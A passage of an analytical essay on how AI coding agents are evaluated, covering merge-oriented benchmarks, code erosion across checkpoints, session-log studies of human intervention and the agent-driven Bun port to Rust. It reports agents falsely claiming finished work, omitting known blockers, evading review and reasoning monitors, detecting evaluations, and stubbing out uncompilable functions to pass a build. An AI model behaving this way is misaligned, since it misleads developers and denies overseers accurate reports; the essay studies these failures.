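METR has looked for such refusals. In August 2025 it compared automatic grading with human judgement, and agents did substantially worse under human judgement. In 2026 it studied whether maintainers would merge code that had passed the tests. Lu and colleagues summarise METR's experiments as showing that models with high benchmark scores often write patches that human maintainers would not accept. "Often" is too vague to identify a row of the table, but it suggests that a refusal rate of 10% is optimistic.

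FrontierCode tries to build maintainers' judgement into the grading. Cognition launched it in June 2026 with 150 tasks. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

For each task, the maintainer wrote a list of criteria and marked some as blocking, meaning that a patch that failed one could not be merged. Blocking criteria always cover correct behaviour, and they can also cover speed or the size of the change. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including non-blocking ones such as readability.

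| What the graders check | How they check it | When the patch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Run hidden tests | Every test passes |
| Does it work, if there are many valid designs? | A language model first adapts the tests to the agent's design | The adapted tests pass |
| Does it build, follow the formatting rules and leave other features intact? | Run the project's own commands | The commands finish without error |
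| Are the agent's own tests any good? | Run them on the old, unrepaired code | They fail |
| Does it stay within scope? | Check which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a language model | The change is within the limits |
| Is the code well written? | A language model reads the change against written guidance | Its rating reaches a threshold |

The check on the agent's own tests is whether they fail on the code as it was before the repair. If an agent repairs `kernS` and adds a test for an input that never crashed, that test passes on the old code too, so it would not catch the bug if it came back.

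Cognition addresses false negatives by having a language model adapt the tests. If the agent gives a function a different name from the one in the reference solution, the model edits the test to match, and the test then runs as usual. This would presumably have made the scikit-learn task fairer. As with the tests that Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen, an edit may go too far.

Cognition tried to catch such errors in advance. Each task's author acted as a lazy or adversarial programmer and tried to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether the criteria would reject it. The author also had to write four solutions that would get different scores between 0 and 100%, because criteria that give every decent patch the same score can't rank them. Cognition's researchers reviewed every task and solved some themselves.

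Lu and colleagues say that the benchmark gives 81% fewer wrong grades than other benchmarks, but they describe the figure inconsistently. In one place it is the reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another the reduction in all misclassifications compared with "other leading benchmarks". Cognition did the comparison itself and keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. This protects the benchmark from the exposure that OpenAI found in Verified but also prevents outsiders from checking it.

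The requests are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's because Cognition thinks current models need less guidance and should infer what the maintainer wants. They can still be detailed. For example, the request for `LOG_WARNING()` names the function and its file and lists three things the function must do, in about 50 words. It comes with more than 100 words of rules on testing, formatting and branches, much like an AGENTS.md file. A weak score on FrontierCode could reflect poor code or a failure to guess an unstated preference, and the two may look the same to a maintainer.

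### What the scores show

Cognition ran each model five times at every effort setting and reported its average score at its best setting. The 150 tasks form three nested sets, Diamond (the 50 hardest), Main (the 100 hardest) and Extended (all 150). At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led on every set, scoring 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens that Claude Opus 4.8 did.

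Each set includes the harder sets, so the averages can be separated into bands that don't overlap. The results are approximate because a model's best effort setting may differ between sets.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hardest | 13% | 4% |
| Middle 50 | 55% | 28% |
| 50 easiest | 87% | 79% |

The best open-source model at the time was eight points behind the leader on the easiest third of tasks, and neither was close to dependable on the hardest third. Claude Opus 4.8's headline score of 51.8% averages tasks it nearly always completed acceptably with tasks it nearly always did not, so a developer who knew how hard their task was would learn much more from the score for each third than from the average.

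These figures are scores, which are never higher than the pass rate. If a model passes 20% of tasks and its passing patches meet 67% of the weighted criteria on average, its score is 13.4%. So more than 13.4% of Claude Opus 4.8's patches on Diamond may have met every condition for merging. The scores also don't show how badly a patch failed, because a patch that puts one line of a warning in the wrong place gets the same zero as one that doesn't compile.

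Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, is a harder version of the benchmark. Its tasks come from more projects and cover more kinds of work, such as security patches and performance improvements. The grading criteria are stricter about correctness, design and thoroughness. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, in codebases that are 25% larger.

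| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

On version 1.1 all six models scored within eight points of one another, but on version 2.0 the top model leads the last by almost 22 points. Claude Opus 5.5 lost about a sixth of its score, while SWE-2 lost more than half and fell from third place to sixth. A buyer who took the older results as a near tie would have misjudged how the models compare on harder work. Cognition made the standards stricter and the tasks larger at the same time, so nobody can tell from these totals how much each change lowered the scores.

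GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol came out three weeks later. OpenAI reported a half-point gap between them on version 2.0, but that doesn't show where either would rank among the six above.

Even so, scores have risen since June, when the best result on the 100 hardest tasks was 34.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 has since scored 54.6% on what appears to be the same set after one revision. Cognition still wrote in October that models struggle to infer what users intend and to anticipate the long-term consequences of their changes, so people have to step in. Cognition has a commercial reason to describe the problem as unsolved, since it sells a product meant to solve it, but its own leaderboard is consistent with the description.

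### Code that has to be extended

A maintainer who approves a patch is predicting that the code will be easy enough to change later. FrontierCode grades patches on that prediction without checking whether it comes true. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by making agents build on their own earlier work.

The benchmark has 36 programming problems, split into 196 stages called checkpoints. An agent starts the first checkpoint in an empty folder and writes a program that meets a specification. At each later checkpoint it gets a new specification and its own code, but no record of its earlier conversation, and must extend the program. In one problem the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Then it must support JavaScript and C++, then match code by structure, then fix the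 matches automatically, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the program at the start has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

The specifications describe only the program's external behavior. Unlike other benchmarks, they don't name the functions to write, because that would give away part of the design. The agents never see the tests or their results. A checkpoint counts as fully solved only if the code passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint can prevent all the later ones from being fully solved. Orlanski and colleagues therefore also report two easier measures, whether the code passes all the new tests and whether it passes all the new tests for features that the specification mentions or shows.

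They ran 15 models, most of them in their developers' own coding agents, with a prompt that asked only for a solution. The table shows five of the models. Erosion and verbosity, explained below, measure code quality, and lower is better for both.

| Model | Fully solved | All new tests pass | Core tests pass | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% |
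| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 64% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 76% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 75% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 76% | 48% |

GPT-5.5's best result, 14.8%, is 29 of 196 checkpoints, and no agent completed any of the 36 problems from start to finish. GPT-5.5 correctly built the features that the specification spelled out 66.8% of the time, but it usually then failed on rarer inputs, error handling or something that had worked before. The agents had to infer some of the rarer cases from the specification, so a few of those failures may reflect the test writers' preferences rather than bugs, although the researchers say they revised ambiguous tests after trial runs.

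As the programs grew, the average pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times.

The two quality measures can change while every test continues to pass. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions which are already complex. To calculate it, the researchers give each function *f* a mass:

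mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines in *f*)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, roughly one plus the number of branch points in a function. Erosion is the share of the total mass of all functions that belongs to functions with a CC above 10.

Suppose a program has three functions, with CCs of 4, 5 and 12 and lengths of 16, 25 and 36 lines. Their masses are 16, 25 and 72, so erosion is 72 / 113, or 64%. An agent then has to add support for Go, which takes six more branches and 28 lines. If it puts them in the largest function, that function's mass doubles to 144 and erosion rises to 78%. If it writes a new function for them, the largest function doesn't change and erosion falls to 48%. The program behaves identically either way, and the difference only causes trouble when somebody has to add another language, such as Rust.

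Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and it deteriorated several times faster than those human projects did over their histories. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because maintainers of an established project reject poor patches and nobody reviewed the agents' code. But that lack of review does match how a developer works when they hand over one task after another and never look at the result.

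Orlanski and colleagues also tried prompts that stressed code quality, which produced cleaner programs at the first checkpoint. They report reductions in initial erosion and verbosity of up to a third in the abstract, but of up to 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity in the body of the paper. The code then deteriorated as fast as it did without these prompts, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The prompts also raised the cost of a checkpoint by 12.1% and lowered correctness by 2.3 points.

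The prompts may still be worth using. At 1.3 points per checkpoint, a program that starts 20 points cleaner would take about 15 checkpoints to lose that lead, and the longest problem has eight. But asking for tidy code in an instruction file evidently doesn't stop the decline, and a team planning years of changes would need to restructure the code from time to time.

Pass rates fell as erosion rose, but the later specifications were also more demanding, so the runs don't prove that untidy code caused the failures. A few hours of successive changes also don't reproduce the months over which people forget why a program is built as it is. The study covers only Python, and its newest models are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's models became cleaner, with erosion falling from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5. Erosion in Anthropic's Opus models rose from 70% to 76%, a change too small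 to mean much when results varied so widely between checkpoints.

### When the agent reports its own work

All of these benchmarks grade the code, but a person who has left an agent alone usually sees its closing message first, and that message can be misleading. The agent may mistakenly report that it has finished, as Anthropic's often did. It may deliberately claim to have done something it did not do. Or it may describe its work accurately but leave out an obstacle.

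Suppose an agent fixes a server that crashes on an empty request to `/import`, but can't check that the mobile app's nightly request still works because the test database won't start. The report "Fixed the crash and added a test" would be true, unlike "Fixed, all tests pass", but it would give the developer no reason to check the app. If the fix is correct, hidden tests will pass whichever message the agent writes. If the fix is wrong, the developer would have known where to look had the message mentioned the database.

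OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), published six weeks after GitHub's claim, says that the most common failures in deployed models involve simple deception, such as pretending to have completed a task. OpenAI wrote that it had reduced such deception in GPT-5, partly by training the model to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or underspecified, but that these measures were not perfect. A "large implementation" requested with "minimal prompting" may well be such a task, in which case OpenAI wanted the model to say so or ask a question before delivering a finished product.

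In the same work, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to reduce covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They trained versions of two older models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a written rule against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models might have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising a test.

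Honest reporting has not improved steadily since then. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's reading of the system card, GPT-6 Astra fabricated completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also never tried to get around Codex's automatic review of risky actions, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 5% of cases. But OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short on staying within its authorisation and on "how it communicates back to the user". OpenAI had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human assistance, the use that depends most on accurate reports.

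OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 has a separate section on this subject, headed "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that holds up a piece of work. The card's summary, as thezvi quotes it, reports that the two models omitted known obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did, but gives no figure for the difference.

A developer can guard against some of this with standing instructions that require the agent to list what it could not check, although an agent that leaves out obstacles may leave them off the list too. Developers can also monitor the model's written reasoning, where an obstacle may appear even if the closing message omits it. But OpenAI's summary also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests, and that it shows more signs of detecting when it is being evaluated, so OpenAI's measured rates may understate how often it leaves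 things out in ordinary work.

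## How much people intervene in real use

Premise 5 of the argument for GitHub's claim was that GPT-5 had no more human help in its benchmark run than a user will give. Nobody can step in while an agent works on SWE-bench, so human corrections during the run can't have raised the score. In ordinary use people can step in, and their help may account for part of an agent's success. Records of real sessions show how often people step in, but not how the same sessions would have ended if nobody had. Most of the published data also come from Anthropic's Claude Code, so they contain little about GPT-5 in Copilot.

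### Ways to count supervision

Suppose a developer asks an agent to stop the server from crashing on empty requests to `/import`. The developer approves three commands, stops the agent when it opens the wrong file, tells it which file to edit, and later points out that a valid empty list must still succeed. They then delete a third of the new code before committing the rest to the project's history. The job took three messages, three approvals, one interruption and one or two corrections, depending on whether the message about the file counts as a correction.

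| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per task | Messages the person sent | Whether a message corrected the agent or gave it the next job |
| Corrections | Objections to the agent's work | Mistakes that nobody noticed or that the person fixed by hand |
| Interruptions | Times the person stopped the agent mid-run | The reason for stopping, and any objection made after the run |
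| Approvals | Actions the person allowed | Whether the person read the action first |
| Time between human actions | How long the agent ran alone | Whether anyone was watching, and how hard the work was |
| Share of output discarded | Code the person did not keep | Bad code that the person kept |

Run length is the easiest of these measures to misread. If an agent works for 50 minutes without a human action, the developer may have trusted it with a hard task, or may have left and forgotten about it. The task may also have been easy but slow, like running a 20-minute test suite twice.

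None of the six measures counts the time people spend reading code. If a reviewer spends an hour on a change and finds nothing wrong, the session log doesn't record it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude produces more code.

### Corrections in recorded sessions

Developers who install a tool called Entire can log their sessions with coding agents and publish the logs alongside their code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a public collection of these logs, and Kim and colleagues took their real requests from it. The first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions. By September the collection had almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with more than 229,000 prompts.

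The researchers divided sessions into turns, each made up of one prompt and everything the agent did in response. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after it finished, by correcting it, rejecting the work or reporting that it didn't run properly. Together that is about half of all turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

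The 45.7% is uncertain because a small language model assigned the labels. In a test on 100 prompts, it agreed with human judges 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback. If it erred equally often in both directions, the true share would be about 43%. If all its mistakes were false alarms, the share would be about 25%. The definition also includes users who changed their minds, such as "actually, let's do X instead", so not every correction means that the agent did something wrong. But few users changed their overall goal during a session. The most common type, which the researchers call an "expert nitpicker", keeps the same goal and corrects how the agent carries it out.

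In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user committed, and users pushed back about as often in those sessions as in others. Users often stepped in just as the agent was about to start editing. The tool call that Claude Code uses to leave planning mode made up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

About 59% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit. Users deleted most of the rest, and when the researchers checked 100 of these deletions by hand, 92 did not reappear in any form. In the April release, 44% of the code was committed, but the later sample had over three times as many projects and a smaller share of Claude Code sessions, so the rise may not mean that agents improved.

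A high survival rate can also mean that nobody checked the code closely. When the agent wrote nearly everything, 65% of its code survived, compared with 56% when the user wrote some too. But an automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. The difference may be less serious than it looks, because a third of all the findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside build scripts. Still, judging by survival rate alone would make the less safe sessions look better.

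The sessions come from early adopters working on public projects, and 16% come from the company that makes Entire. The sample does not include sessions whose output the user abandoned completely, so it probably makes agents look more successful than they are.

Rates of interruption and pushback stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, although model developers released several stronger models in that time. In *SWE-Together*, where every agent attempts the same tasks with a simulated user, more capable agents needed fewer corrections. (The simulated user can't interrupt a run or edit files, so the benchmark measures only what the user writes between turns.) Both findings could be true if people give better agents harder work. A steady correction rate would then not reflect the agents' progress, but a developer who uses an agent for the hardest work it can manage would still correct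 it about as often as before.

### Approvals, run length and experience

Anthropic has data on far more people, though only for its own products. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the interface other companies use to build on Claude.

| | SWE-chat, Claude Code sessions | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
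| Median turn | About 20 seconds | About 45 seconds |
| Longest 0.1% of turns | Over 55 minutes | Over 45 minutes in early January |
| Turns the user interrupted | 4.5% | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Agent stopped to ask | About 3% of turns | More often than users interrupted |

The last row shows a real disagreement. SWE-chat found agent stops to be much rarer than Anthropic did and calls this surprising. The results may differ partly because the two sources count stops differently. SWE-chat's example of a stop is a call to a special tool for asking the user questions, and counting only those calls would miss a question at the end of an ordinary message. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 21% were to get test results or other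 diagnostic information.

Anthropic also looked at why people interrupt Claude. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone, so an interruption count includes some sessions that went well.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length (the duration that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, then fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. If turn length depended only on the model, it should have jumped when a new model came out and stayed at the new level. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. That is plausible, but users may also be withholding autonomy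 because they have seen the agent make mistakes.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often (see table). Anthropic suggests that they watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of checking every step. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more steering. Either way, people still supervised the work after turning off approvals, and a count of approvals alone would have missed this.

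### Who decides what

A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session and listed the decisions made in it. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

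A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took about ten actions per prompt. This is good evidence that people can leave the steps to the agent, one of the four meanings of minimal prompting. It is much weaker evidence for the other three, because users made most of the decisions about the result and usually sent several prompts.

Users who knew more about the task got more work from each prompt. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, whatever their profession. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce.

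| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words of agent output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success when the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% |

Much of the gap in the first row comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic compared users with similar tasks, occupations and models, each step up the scale added about 9% to the number of actions. The four steps from novice to expert would add about 41%, compared with a raw gap of 140%.

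Verified success means that a model judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novices reached it in 15% of all their sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at the middle of the scale or above. Novices also gave up more often. Of the novice sessions that ran into trouble, 19% failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

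The classifier rated expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions, so the users who got the most from a single prompt were, partly by definition, the ones who wrote precise prompts. It also used who corrected whom as a sign of expertise, so a session in which Claude had to keep correcting the user might receive both a low expertise rating and a poor outcome. Anthropic's controls can't remove that overlap, and the study doesn't prove that expertise caused the success.

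It also left out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and nobody is there to reply. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Unattended work would have the fewest interventions, so the averages above describe people who had chosen to stay involved.

### What the laboratories report about their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish figures on how much of the companies' own research is done by agents without help. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics".

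According to the same announcement, more than half of the successful tasks in the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. This figure leaves out failures. If agents had succeeded on 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% of all the tasks successfully without help. The figure also counts a one-word answer as an intervention, just as it does an hour of rewriting. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

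By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. People can't watch several agents as closely as one, so some of the tasks without interventions may have had little supervision. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was planning at that level. Anthropic found a similar division of labour among its customers.

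Anthropic's internal figures are more favourable. It reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though humans still supervise that work. Anthropic's models also made the ratings behind this estimate.

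Both companies reported on themselves, using their own definitions and their own models as judges. Anthropic's 26% is a share of research work, while OpenAI's "over half" is a share of successful tasks of a particular length, so the two figures can't support a ranking of the companies' agents.

### The port of Bun

The rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is one of the largest software projects publicly credited to coding agents. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it mostly in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines, not counting comments, into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The translation took 11 days and about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and cost about $165,000 at public prices.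 Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The software exists, and Willison (2026), a software developer, found that his own copy of Claude Code contained a version of Bun newer than any official release, which fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code now runs on the Rust port. But Sumner is the only source for how much supervision the work needed.

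He supplied a good deal before the agents wrote any Rust:

- Two decisions about method. The agents would translate everything at once, and the new code would follow the old as closely as possible.
- About three hours of discussion with Claude on how to express Bun's existing patterns in Rust, which Claude saved as a guide called PORTING.md.
- An instruction to analyse how long each piece of data must stay in memory and record the results in a second file. He read this material himself after other agents had reviewed it.
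- A trial on three files out of 1,448.
- Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million checks and works whichever language Bun is written in.

The old program mattered even more than the guides, because an agent unsure what should happen in a rare case could read the Zig code to find out.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading their output and telling Claude to change the workflows. About two minutes into the full run, the agents began using commands that hid or erased one another's unsaved changes, so he had Claude ban those commands. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Agents had also begun writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.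 He also limited memory and processor use after the tests strained the machine.

Each of these corrections was short but changed the behaviour of dozens of agents at once. Counting interventions per line of code would make Sumner's contribution look negligible, but without the ban on those commands the agents would presumably have kept destroying one another's work.

Sumner could not have read all the output, because the finished change added more than a million lines in 11 days, or over 60 lines a minute, day and night. According to Bun's post, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two versions, read a lot of the code side by side, and made sure that the tests were really running before he accepted the change.

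Set against the four meanings of minimal prompting, the port comes out like this:

| Meaning | Was the port minimal? |
|---|---|
| Few words | Only in proportion to the output. The one instruction he reproduces at length is about 80 words, and he held three hours of discussion first |
| Little information | No. The old code, the guides and the tests specified nearly everything |
| No prescribed steps | Partly. He set the order of the stages and the review procedure, and the agents decided how to write each file |
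| No interventions | No. He monitored and corrected the workflows for most of the 11 days |

Sumner writes that he did not simply tell Claude to rewrite Bun without mistakes and hope for the best, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* makes the same point. Sumner's summary credits one engineer "closely monitoring" Claude Code.

The whole test suite passed on every platform before he merged the port, with no tests skipped or deleted, but the port still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one, the agents translated a Zig check into its closest Rust equivalent. Zig always runs the code inside such a check, while Rust removes it from the version that users receive. That code was needed, so a feature of Bun's development server worked in test builds but sometimes broke in released ones.

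The "large implementations" GitHub had in mind would usually be new, with no earlier version to copy and no existing set of a million checks, so they would probably need more human input for their size than the port did.
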